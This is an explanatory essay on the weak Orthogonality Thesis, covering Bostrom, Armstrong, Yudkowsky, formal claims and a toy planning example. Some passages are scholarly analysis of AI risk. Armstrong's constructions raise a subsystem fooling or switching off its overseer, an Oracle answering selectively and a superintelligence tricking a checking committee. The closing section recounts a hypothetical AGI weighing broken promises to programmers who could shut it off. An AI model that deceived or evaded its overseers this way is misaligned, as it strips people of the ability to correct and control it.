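# The weak form of the Orthogonality Thesis: what a tractable goal shows about possible agents

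## What does the weak form of the Orthogonality Thesis say?

The Orthogonality Thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants, so a very capable machine could in principle pursue almost anything, including ends that people would find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and many arguments about the risks of advanced AI have since used it as a premise. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky divides it into a weak form and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article that he and others have edited since at least 2017.

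According to the weak form of the Orthogonality Thesis, for any tractable goal, there is at least one possible agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable, roughly, if someone could work out how to achieve it and then do so. Under the strong form, this agent also need not be more complicated, inefficient or defective than the goal requires.

### The paperclip maker

Yudkowsky's standing example is a machine that makes paperclips for their own sake. He begins, though, with people. Suppose an alien credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip. People would know how to set about earning it: they would estimate how many paperclips a given plan would yield, and they would look for a plan with a high yield. A machine could ask the same two questions with no payment in view, because paperclips are what it wants. (Whether the step from paid people to an unpaid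 machine is sound needs an argument of its own.)

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve some goal. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one pursued only as a means. In this example, paperclips are an instrumental goal for the paid humans but the final goal for the machine, whose instrumental goals are steel, electricity and money.

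A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. A very small one is "buy wire when stock runs low, otherwise bend it". A utility function, U, specifies a goal exactly by scoring outcomes. Here U is the number of paperclips. The machine's first question is then what E[U | π] is, meaning how many paperclips it should expect if it follows π. Its second question is which π would make this number high. An agent optimises U if it searches competently for such a policy and acts on the result. It need not find the best policy, which is usually beyond any real computer in a complicated world.

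A goal is tractable when feasible computation can find good policies for it and someone can carry them out in the world. Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions that bring about outward results. Suppose a paperclip maker had special trouble ensuring that it kept wanting paperclips, or designing successors that wanted them too. Under Yudkowsky's rule, that trouble would be evidence against the thesis. If defenders could instead cite it to declare paperclip-making intractable, the thesis would be true by definition. Extra difficulty would count against the strong form, and impossibility would refute the weak form as well.

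The design space is the set of all possible agent designs, including those that nobody would build or could build soon. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small cluster inside it. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but among all possible minds they are very similar, because their brains have nearly the same architecture. The thesis claims that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the whole space. Yudkowsky allows that some designs can accept only certain kinds of goal.

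### Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky

Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point represents a possible agent. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the example of chess computers, which differ in strength but share one goal. They also doubt that goals lie along a single line, so the graph is best taken as a metaphor. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The points on the graph represent only logically possible agents, and Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine some chosen goal.

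Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in the instrumental sense. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, calls Bostrom's formulation canonical and agrees that it presupposes this sense. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis on that reading, which they connect with the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If intelligence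 also included good judgement about what is worth wanting, the thesis would be a different and much more doubtful claim.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends a narrower thesis. He says Bostrom's thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and so cannot be combined with every level of it. He also drops the suggestion that intelligence and goals can be varied in a running agent, and makes a claim only about which agents could exist. Since it is easy to make a capable agent less intelligent, only the claim about highly intelligent agents needs defending. His restricted thesis is "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and make no essential reference to the agent's intelligence.

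Armstrong then takes "can exist" in two ways. It can mean that an agent is possible in theory, or that people could build it if they could build AI at all. He also suggests an informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream among its goals.

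Yudkowsky's version uses tractability in place of Armstrong's provisos. His weak form says that because paperclip-making is a tractable goal, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal." The word "optimizes" implies intelligence in the instrumental sense, which means predicting the results of policies and searching for good ones. The strong form adds that the agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" or suffer from "weird defects of reflectivity", such as a blind spot that keeps it from examining its own aims and perhaps noticing that paperclips are pointless. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as an equally gifted one that makes them for pay.

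### Four claims that share a name

These formulations, and the arguments that cite them, conflate at least four claims. Let a be any agent in the design space and G a goal. T(G) means "G is tractable", and O(a, G) means "a optimises G".

1. One particular tractable goal, say paperclip-making, has a possible agent that optimises it. With G fixed as that goal: T(G) → ∃a O(a, G).
2. Every tractable goal has such an agent: ∀G [T(G) → ∃a O(a, G)].
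3. Every tractable goal has such an agent at little extra cost. If C(a) is the cost of the agent's thinking, S(G) the cost of searching for good policies for G, and c a small allowance: ∀G [T(G) → ∃a (O(a, G) and C(a) ≤ S(G) + c)].
4. Intelligence and goals are statistically independent. For every goal G and level of intelligence i: P(G | i) = P(G).

From here on, "weak form" means claim 1 together with its generalisation, claim 2. Yudkowsky's sentence about paperclips covers only claim 1, but his reasoning does not depend on the goal being paperclips. Claim 3, the strong form, entails claim 2, and claim 2 entails claim 1 for any goal that is in fact tractable. In Yudkowsky's wording, the allowance c is zero.

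There is more than one way to measure the difficulty in claim 3. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a critique of the strong form, suggests using the length of the agent's code. This would be about the length of the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. Yudkowsky writes mainly about how hard the thinking is. The two measures may differ, because a short program can take a very long time to run.

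Unlike the first three claims, claim 4 needs a probability distribution over agents, for instance over those that companies will train in the next twenty years. It is also not a stronger version of those claims, since claims 2 and 4 can each be true while the other is false. If every possible agent wanted only paperclips, learning how intelligent one of them was would tell an observer nothing new about its goal, so claim 4 would be true and claim 2 false. If nearly all highly intelligent agents were kind while less intelligent ones had many different goals, claim 4 would be false, but claim 2 could still be true because it needs only one unusual agent for each goal.

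The word "orthogonal" makes the confusion easy. Sasha Cooper, in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), found that the most popular replies in two online discussions among statisticians explained the word as "not correlated". Cooper also polled readers on what the thesis implies about intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 answered that the two have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and one reader objected that "no relationship" could mean "no strict logical implication", so the polls can't reliably show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

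The order of the quantifiers in claim 2 also matters. The claim is that for each goal there is some agent, possibly a different one each time, not that a single agent could take on any goal (∃a ∀G). *Orthogonality is expensive*, by Beren Millidge, similarly distinguishes orthogonality "in design", where builders could construct a system for any goal, from orthogonality "at runtime", where one system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge's objection that orthogonality is "expensive" concerns the runtime kind, so it doesn't count against the weak form.

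The labels "weak" and "strong" are no more reliable than "orthogonal". Taylor uses "Weak Orthogonality" for Yudkowsky's opening statement that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue any kind of goal, and the introductory article *What is the orthogonality thesis?* also uses "weak" for the general claim that such agents are possible. Both are close to claim 2 but omit its condition about tractability. Armstrong uses "the strong Orthogonality thesis" for a claim about which agents can exist, and contrasts it with a "still weaker thesis" that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant by the weaker thesis that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but that readers will naturally take it to mean something closer to claim 4.

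A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, uses "strong" in yet another sense, for a claim about which goals are likely to last through training, self-modification and competition. It concedes outright that a brilliant paperclip maker exists somewhere in the design space. So a writer who rejects "strong orthogonality" may be rejecting claim 3, or a claim about likelihood that Yudkowsky's strong form does not contain.

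### Hume's precedent and the opposing view

The thesis resembles David Hume's separation of reason from desire. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, written in the eighteenth century, Hume argued that we use reason to find out what is true and what causes what, but that we care about the results only because of some passion. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, but he cares about the sum only because he wants the debt paid. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He allowed that reason can show that a desire rests on a false belief or that the chosen means will not work, but he held that it is otherwise "not contrary to reason" to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. An earlier version of Yudkowsky's article applied the point to machines, saying that an agent with this preference could still form accurate models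 of the world and find effective policies. Hume's claim is about what can motivate anyone, whereas the weak form requires only that one suitable agent be possible for each tractable goal. Bostrom's argument therefore draws support from Hume without depending on him. Even if beliefs about what is good can sometimes move an agent by themselves, an agent with a strong enough standing desire for paperclips might go on making them.

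The thesis opposes the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine must end up with one particular goal. Yudkowsky calls such views "inevitabilist". One example is the view that every AI will come to pursue only its own survival. Another is that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. Armstrong found people who held such views. A. Kornai's starting point for machine ethics was the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. M. Waser held that any AI would drift towards certain moralities, given some mild starting conditions.

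With H(a) for "a is highly intelligent" and F(a) for the final goal that a ends up with, inevitabilism is the claim that ∃G* ∀a [H(a) → F(a) = G*]. A single highly intelligent agent that ends up with a different goal would refute it. But inevitabilism and the weak form could both be false, if many goals are possible for intelligent agents but a few tractable ones are not. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a discussion with Yudkowsky, Anton Geraschenko agreed that strong inevitability is unreasonable but denied that it is the only alternative to orthogonality. Taylor formulates a milder rival, the "Diagonality Thesis", on which final goals *tend* to converge as intelligence increases. A single possible paperclip maker would not refute this thesis, because a tendency allows exceptions.

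## How does a tractable goal lead to a possible agent?

The case for the weak form rests mainly on what people could do if they were paid. Yudkowsky raises the alien's offer from a million dollars to a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip, which would make paperclips everyone's top priority. He notes that people would still grow and eat food, and would choose their other activities by how many more paperclips would result. The full argument from these paid people to an unpaid machine has six steps.

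1. If aliens paid for each paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many, and could then make them.
2. So there is a feasible procedure that takes in facts about the world and returns a policy π for which E[U | π], the expected number of paperclips, is high.
3. The payment gives people a reason to use this procedure, but the procedure itself does not need it.
4. So a machine could run the procedure and carry out the policies it returns, without any payment.
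5. A machine that goes on doing this optimises the number of paperclips.
6. So at least one possible agent optimises the number of paperclips.

The first two steps establish only that paperclip-making is tractable, and any other tractable goal meets that condition by definition. The remaining steps do not depend on anything specific to paperclips, so if they work for paperclip-making, they work for every tractable goal.

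The move from people to a procedure assumes that working something out is a process that could also run outside a human head. Armstrong explicitly treats humans as algorithms with some randomness, because every known law of nature is algorithmic, though he adds that this is not vital to his case. Someone who thinks human insight is not computable could agree that people would make paperclips for aliens but deny that any computer could do the same. However, the design space is not limited to computers, so this person would also have to explain why no agent made of, say, living tissue could do it.

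The argument also assumes that competence remains when the payment is removed, that running the procedure amounts to having the goal, and that the machine keeps the goal long enough to act on it. It shows only that a machine about as capable as the people in the example is possible. To extend the argument to more capable agents, Yudkowsky imagines the aliens paying a superintelligent version of us.

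### A three-day example

In a very small example of the procedure, an agent has one machine and three days. Each day it either builds, which triples its number of machines, or produces, which yields ten items per machine. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans.

| Plan | Machines at the end | Items made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| build, build, build | 27 | 0 |
| build, build, produce | 9 | 90 |
| build, produce, build | 9 | 30 |
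| build, produce, produce | 3 | 60 |
| produce, build, build | 9 | 10 |
| produce, build, produce | 3 | 40 |
| produce, produce, build | 3 | 20 |
| produce, produce, produce | 1 | 30 |

The agent predicts the outcome of each plan, scores it with U, and picks the plan with the highest score: π* = argmax U(π). If U is the number of paperclips, the agent picks build, build, produce, which yields 90 paperclips. It spends the first two of its three days building machines and making no paperclips, even though it doesn't value machines for their own sake.

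If the machines are looms and U is the number of blankets, the predictions, the comparison and the winning plan are the same as before. If the agent scores plans by −U instead, it picks build, build, build and ends up with 27 machines and no blankets. Only a minus sign has changed, and the agent is as good at predicting and comparing as it was. Paying the agent a million dollars per blanket would multiply every number in the last column by a million, but the ranking would stay the same.

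The example favours the thesis, because the agent knows exactly what each plan will do and can try them all. Thirty days would give 2³⁰ plans, more than a billion. Also, nobody in the real world has a complete list of options.

### Taking the payment away

People who make paperclips for pay also have other motives, such as curiosity, fear of accidents and a dislike of wasted effort. Perhaps a machine would need these motives to do the job, even if it didn't need pay.

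Yudkowsky argues that a machine that cares only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism if it could tell that this would help it make more of them. A critic who says the machine would take no interest in the subject, and so would fall behind more curious rivals, is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the machine does, namely to study electromagnetism for a while. But a machine that estimates the results of policies at least as well as the critic would find this policy too, and would do the research for the same reason that the three-day agent builds machines.

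This answer assumes that the machine can compute such estimates. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that it could not. His objection is the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant to a decision without first examining everything that might be. He thinks animals avoid the problem because evolution gave them many built-in values that rule out most options in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. An agent with only a single utility function would have to judge every possible sequence of steps by its effect on U, and the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and endless other threats. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal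 to stop termites increases the risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that the search is physically uncomputable, however much computing power the agent has. If he is right, the aliens' workers succeed partly because they have other values, and a machine that wanted only paperclips would lack something that makes them competent.

This is a serious objection to an agent that looks for the very best plan by checking all of them. But an agent can optimise U, in the sense that the weak form requires, if it searches competently, and the paid humans do not list every obstacle either. A huge number of plans also need not mean a long search. In the example, let Vₙ be the most items that one machine can lead to in n days. With one day left, V₁ = 10. With more days left, the agent can either produce or build, so

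Vₙ = max(10 + Vₙ₋₁, 3Vₙ₋₁).

Vₙ₋₁ is at least 10, so building is always better until the last day. An agent with thirty days can therefore find the best plan with 29 comparisons.

Real problems are rarely this tidy, and the useful shortcuts are often rules of thumb like the ones Heylighen describes. His own account of evolution suggests that a machine could have such rules without having human or animal values. He holds that our tastes, fears and urges exist because they served a single criterion, fitness, and that no separate part of the organism contains this criterion. A process that kept or discarded rules of thumb according to how many paperclips they led to might produce many rules that serve paperclip-making. The resulting agent would not be the rigid maximiser that he criticises, and its rules would sometimes conflict, as ours do, but it would still pursue paperclips competently,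 which is enough for the weak form. Heylighen's objection suggests that changing a real agent's goal may be much harder than adding a minus sign, but that is mainly a problem for the strong form.

### Having the goal and keeping it

If a machine calculated excellent plans for making paperclips, printed them and stopped, it would be odd to say that it wanted paperclips. Bostrom suggests that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes, so the argument needs a machine that carries out the plans as well as finding them. Even then, someone might doubt that paperclips are its goal.

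One reply considers only behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call a system goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that assuming it optimises U helps to predict its behaviour. Their score measures how much better such predictions are than random guesses. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, about 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A system that cannot affect U also scores 0, which fits the weak form's restriction to tractable goals.

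The three-day agent gets the highest possible score, which is about 2.08 because it makes three choices between two options and each can contribute up to ln 2. The agent with the reversed score also gets 2.08 for the same U, because an agent that reliably avoids making paperclips is just as predictable as one that makes them. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this could be fixed by giving a negative sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random behaviour. Random plans in the example make 35 items on average, so the agent that makes 90 would get a positive score and the one that makes none would get a negative score.

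However, a paid worker who followed the same plan would score as high as the machine, so this measure does not distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. Asking what the system would do if circumstances changed helps to tell them apart. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

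Suppose one machine follows a fixed list (build, build, produce) and another runs the search. Both make 90 paperclips. Then building stops working, and both machines receive this information. The machine with the search now produces on all three days and makes 30 paperclips, while the machine with the list still spends two days trying to build and makes 10. Only the machine with the search is an agent by this definition, although Kenton and colleagues would also count the list and its designer together as an agent if the designer would have written a different list for a different world. They treat thermostats the same way. So the machine in the argument has to run the procedure again when the facts change.

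The same kind of test separates the machine from the paid workers. If the aliens started paying for blankets, the workers would switch to blankets, while the machine would keep making paperclips.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a high score shows only that a system fits a formal model, which the observer has to choose. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always draw finer distinctions than the mouse's behaviour can settle. The three-day example has the same difficulty. Build, build, build is the best plan both for an agent that wants no paperclips and for one that wants as many machines as possible. Giving both agents the option of resting would help tell them apart, because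 only the one that wants machines would lose anything by resting. But an observer could then ask whether that agent wants the machines or the metal in them.

These points make it hard to establish exactly which goal a given system has. They are less of a problem for the weak form, which requires only that some possible system fit the description. If a machine made huge numbers of paperclips in many different circumstances, changed its methods whenever they stopped working, and ignored offers of payment to make something else, "it optimises paperclips" would describe it about as well as such descriptions fit anything. These points matter more for the general claim that every tractable goal has a possible agent, because some goals may differ in ways that never affect what an agent does.

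The machine also has to keep its goal until its plan is complete. If the three-day agent dropped its goal after the second day, it would have nine machines but no paperclips. A program that cannot change its own scoring rule meets this condition automatically. Bostrom argues that an agent that could change its final goals would usually have an instrumental reason not to. Whether moral reflection might change them anyway is a separate dispute.

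### The best program that a machine can run

Another argument for possible agents doesn't rely on paid people. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard of rationality that real machines could meet. A perfectly rational chess player would always choose the move that maximised its expected points. No ordinary computer could play this way under tournament rules, because it would run out of time before it finished calculating. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for the best program rather than the best moves.

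Let M be a machine, L the set of programs that it can run, and E the set of environments that it may face. Let V(l) be the expected score on U when M runs program l in those environments. A program l* is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher score:

l* = argmax V(l), for l in L.

For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 67,108,864 bits, L contains at most 2^67,108,864 programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but every program has some expected score, and a finite list of scores has a highest one. So at least one of these programs plays the best chess the computer is capable of, even though nobody knows which.

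The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. For any U that gives each outcome a number, some program on M does best, so every goal seems to have an optimal agent, whether or not the goal is tractable. But this result shows very little, because the best program may still achieve nothing. If M has no way of moving anything in the world, every program makes 0 paperclips, so even a program that does nothing is bounded-optimal for making them.

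The best score for a tractable goal is also high. If h is a score well above what an idle or random program would get, a goal is tractable only if some machine has a program with V(l) ≥ h, and the best program on that machine then also scores at least h. The argument depends almost entirely on tractability. The existence of a maximum adds only that no other program on the same machine would do better.

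The best possible score depends partly on time. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They prove that when there is a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With a deadline of six seconds, this is the rule that takes 5 seconds, because the highest-quality rule finishes too late to be useful. A goal may therefore be tractable on one machine but not on a slower one, but the weak form requires only one machine on which a high score is possible.

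A bounded-optimal program also need not be an agent with a goal. Russell and Subramanian treat U as part of the problem the designer sets and do not require the program to represent it. The best paperclip program might be an enormous collection of reflexes that never estimates the number of paperclips. So the argument shows that some program produces many paperclips, but whether paperclips are its goal depends on the kinds of test that MacDermott, Kenton and their colleagues propose. The more varied the environments in E, the more a successful program has to adjust its behavior, and the more natural it is to describe it as pursuing paperclips.

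### Armstrong's constructions

Armstrong describes several ways someone could in principle build an agent with a chosen goal G. He uses them to show how much a person who denies the thesis would have to deny.

Armstrong begins with an agent that has goal G and unlimited computing power, like AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run. This agent tries to design a limited agent that could exist in our world and would serve G as well as possible. If it succeeds, its design is a possible real-world agent with goal G, even though the designer itself is impossible. Armstrong assumes that G is measurable, so that the designer's reward can depend on it. The argument also requires that an efficient agent with goal G be possible, so the thought experiment cannot prove the thesis on its own.

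Anyone who says that no efficient real-world agent could have goal G must also accept claims that seem implausible. They must say that a highly motivated human society would fail to design such an agent in a million years, even with huge resources and training. In Armstrong's view, they must even say that such a society could not achieve G by its own efforts. He finds that especially hard to believe, and it is false for a goal that people can pursue successfully. This is close to the alien-payment argument, with the society itself as the agent.

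Armstrong's example of an agent under threat addresses the payment more directly. A person with a gun to their head may put great effort into almost any task, and the gun does not change how intelligent they are. Armstrong proposes combining the threatened person and the gunman in a single AI. One part is a human-level agent that values its own survival above all else. The other part can be quite simple because it only has to measure progress on U and punish or erase the rest of the system when progress is poor. He suggests that a corporation and its employee could be combined in the same way, with an internal reward in place of wages. So even if competent work always required some incentive, a designer could build the incentive into the machine, and nobody outside would have to pay.

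For this to work, the simple part has to measure paperclips correctly, and the clever part must be unable to fool it or switch it off. The clever part would have a strong reason to try, since it fears for its life. Armstrong thinks that if the threatened part were anything like a human, it would quickly adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. Either way, the agent is rather twisted. The strong form says that agents need not be twisted in this way, but the weak form is true even if all of them are.

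A third construction uses an Oracle, which Armstrong defines as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. He imagines attaching an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what would result from each action, then takes the action that best serves G. In the three-day example, the Oracle would fill in the table and the human-level AI would choose a row. The combined system would be a superintelligent agent with goal G.

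Armstrong assumes that Oracles are possible, and his construction also needs the human-level AI to think of good actions to ask about. To defend the assumption, he points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. His opponents would have to say that only agents with certain goals have this ability, and that they lose it when their goals change. His argument is persuasive about prediction but less so about honesty, since an Oracle with its own aims might predict accurately and then answer selectively.

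Armstrong's other suggestions depend more on the details. A committee of human-level AIs might check everything a superintelligence does and approve only what serves G, but he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee. Alternatively, an AI that loves humanity might agree to pursue G for one day in return for something very good afterwards. Its owner could switch it off that evening without keeping the bargain and start a fresh copy in the morning.

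*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that much of Armstrong's paper argues against too strong a claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. A critic need only hold that some large categories of goals are out of reach. Armstrong distinguishes these two positions and says that his argument against the more modest one works "in a weaker fashion". That weakness matters for the general claim about every tractable goal, which a single exception would refute, but much less for paperclips, which are easy to count and which people already know how to make.

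### The size of the design space

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds, without describing how any particular agent would work. If a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has a property P has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short reference article, makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 designs.

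Numbers of this size cannot show that a property is possible. There are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is odd. Similarly, no mind can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however many minds there are.

Talk of "chances" suggests a lottery in which each design has some probability p of having the property. If there are N designs and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one has the property is

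1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is 1/N, the chance that at least one of the N designs has the property is about 63%. When p is 1/N², the chance is about 1/N, which for 2^1,000,000 designs is practically zero. When p is 0, the chance is 0 for any N. So the argument works only if p is above zero and not too small compared with 1/N, and someone who thinks that intelligent agents cannot ultimately want paperclips will not accept that. The chances are also not independent, because a law of logic or physics that prevents one design from having the property may prevent all the others from having it too.

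Yudkowsky admits that this kind of argument is "exceptionally generic" and could apply to any property of a mind. He values it mainly for correcting the habit of imagining AI as a strange foreign tribe and asking what its customs are. It is also fair to use the argument to ask for reasons, since anyone who claims that not one of 2^1,000,000 designs could want paperclips should be able to say what rules them all out. The alien-payment argument goes further because it describes how one such design would work. The argument from bounded optimality hardly depends on the number of programs, as long as it is finite. Doubling the memory of a computer that cannot act on the world would vastly increase the number of programs it could run, but the best of them would still make no paperclips.

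## Which goals does the inference leave out?

The argument from paid workers to an unpaid paperclip maker fails for some goals, though not always at the same step. For some goals, nobody could earn the aliens' money. For others, people could earn it, but a machine could not store the goal, or a machine with that final goal would soon lose the intelligence it needed or would fail because nobody was paying it.

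### Goals that nobody could achieve for pay

Yudkowsky's example of a contradictory goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. If U is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, then E[U | π] = 0 for every policy π, so an agent that searched for a good policy could never do better than one that did nothing.

The weak form leaves out contradictory goals because no agent can achieve them, but an agent could still have one. Armstrong gives the example of trying to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". An intelligent agent would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which he notes mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

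Other goals are consistent but hopeless. A hash function turns any data into a short string that is easy to compute but very hard to work backwards from. One such function, SHA-512, produces a string of 512 bits. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe to be zero as often as possible. If the agent can only try one state after another, each has about a 1 in 2^512 chance of hashing to zero, or roughly 1 in 10^154. Even with a mathematical shortcut through SHA-512, the agent would still have to know and control the exact state of everything, including the computer doing the calculation.

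The inference leaves this goal out because it is intractable, not because it is strange. Finding a text file whose hash begins with twenty zero bits is just as strange a goal, but it takes only about a million (2^20) attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds. That goal is tractable, so the weak form covers it.

### Goals that are too big to store or check

Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple an agent. His examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. Bostrom makes a similar allowance, since an agent needs memory to hold complex motives and processing power to use them in decisions.

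These goals can differ from the ones people could pursue for pay. Suppose the aliens keep a price list that fills five planets, and people learn what pays by trial and error. They might earn a great deal without ever reading the list. A machine with the same final goal but no aliens to tell it how well it is doing would have to store the list itself. The design space does include machines the size of five planets, but Armstrong is interested in agents that can work on a reasonable scale. Bostrom adds that an agent may have reason to discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes too many resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. The agent would then have a shorter goal than it started with.

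### Goals about the agent's own mind

If aliens paid people to make a machine less capable, the people could remove half its memory. A machine with the final goal of making itself less capable could competently do the same, but it would not stay competent for long. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. The same problem can arise indirectly, for example if an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be much less efficient. It does not arise if the agent wants to make a different machine less capable.

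Whether this is an exception to the weak form depends on how long an agent has to keep optimising. On the day it removes its memory, the machine does search for a good policy and act on the result. But if the agent has to continue after that, as the argument from paid workers assumes, the goal is an exception, because pursuing it destroys the machine's ability to optimise.

Armstrong takes another example from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove, and he showed how to construct one. If we treat an agent as such a system, it has its own Gödel statement. Armstrong's agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being that it could become. It could not do this after becoming that being, and it cannot do it now either, assuming that the more intelligent being can prove everything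 the current agent can. A different agent with stronger axioms might find the proof easy, so outsiders could earn money for a result that Armstrong's agent can never reach.

Other goals specify the agent's reasoning as well as its results. Yudkowsky's example is to make paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". The paid workers do this, but a machine that values paperclips for their own sake does not. The inference fails here because it assumes the payment can be removed without changing anything else, but this goal requires a motive other than valuing paperclips.

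Another odd goal is to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. People cannot simply decide to believe this, even for a huge reward. A designer might write the belief into a machine, but would have to isolate it from the rest of the machine's arithmetic, or the machine might conclude that four paperclips cannot be arranged in two rows of two. It is unclear whether a sentence that never affects the machine's behavior would count as a belief. Such a machine may be possible, but it would need the kind of twisted design that is unnecessary according to the strong form. Yudkowsky claims orthogonality only to the extent that a goal specifies results and leaves the method open.

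### Why tractability covers only outward actions

A defender of the thesis could deal with every awkward case by calling a goal tractable only if some agent could have and keep it. Yudkowsky's rule that only the search for outward actions counts toward tractability is meant to prevent this.

To see why, let K(G) mean that some agent can acquire G, keep it and pass it on. If K(G) were part of tractability, the weak form would become

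∀G [T(G) ∧ K(G) → ∃a O(a, G)],

which is close to saying that if an agent could have a goal and pursue it well, then an agent could have that goal and pursue it well. Suppose that every machine built to make paperclips came to value all sapient life as soon as it improved itself. On the broad reading, paperclip-making would turn out to be intractable and the weak form would still be true. On Yudkowsky's reading, paperclip-making would still be tractable, since paid people can do it, and the weak form would be false. His reading allows an opponent to win.

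Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave significant probability to a less extreme possibility, though he did not think it the most likely. In that case, only some tractable goals could remain stable in powerful, realistic systems that reflect on themselves. For example, a system that retrains itself has to supervise the result, and it might be able to do so properly only for goals about its own sense data. It could then reliably pursue a high reading on its paperclip counter, but not actual paperclips. If this limit applied to every possible agent, it would refute the weak form.

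Any exception therefore has to be recognisable from the goal itself, before we ask whether an agent could keep it. We can see that a goal is contradictory, enormously long or about the agent's own mind, but examining the goal of making paperclips would not show that paperclip makers always change their minds.

### When an agent has reason to change its goal

A paperclip maker that considered switching to thumbtacks would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer would usually be to keep the one it has. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe situations in which the answer is different. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

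In their story, an AGI that cares only about paperclips reaches roughly human-level intelligence, and its programmers start to worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer turn it off, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it splits the weight equally among paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity, and it makes its code easier to read so that people can check this.

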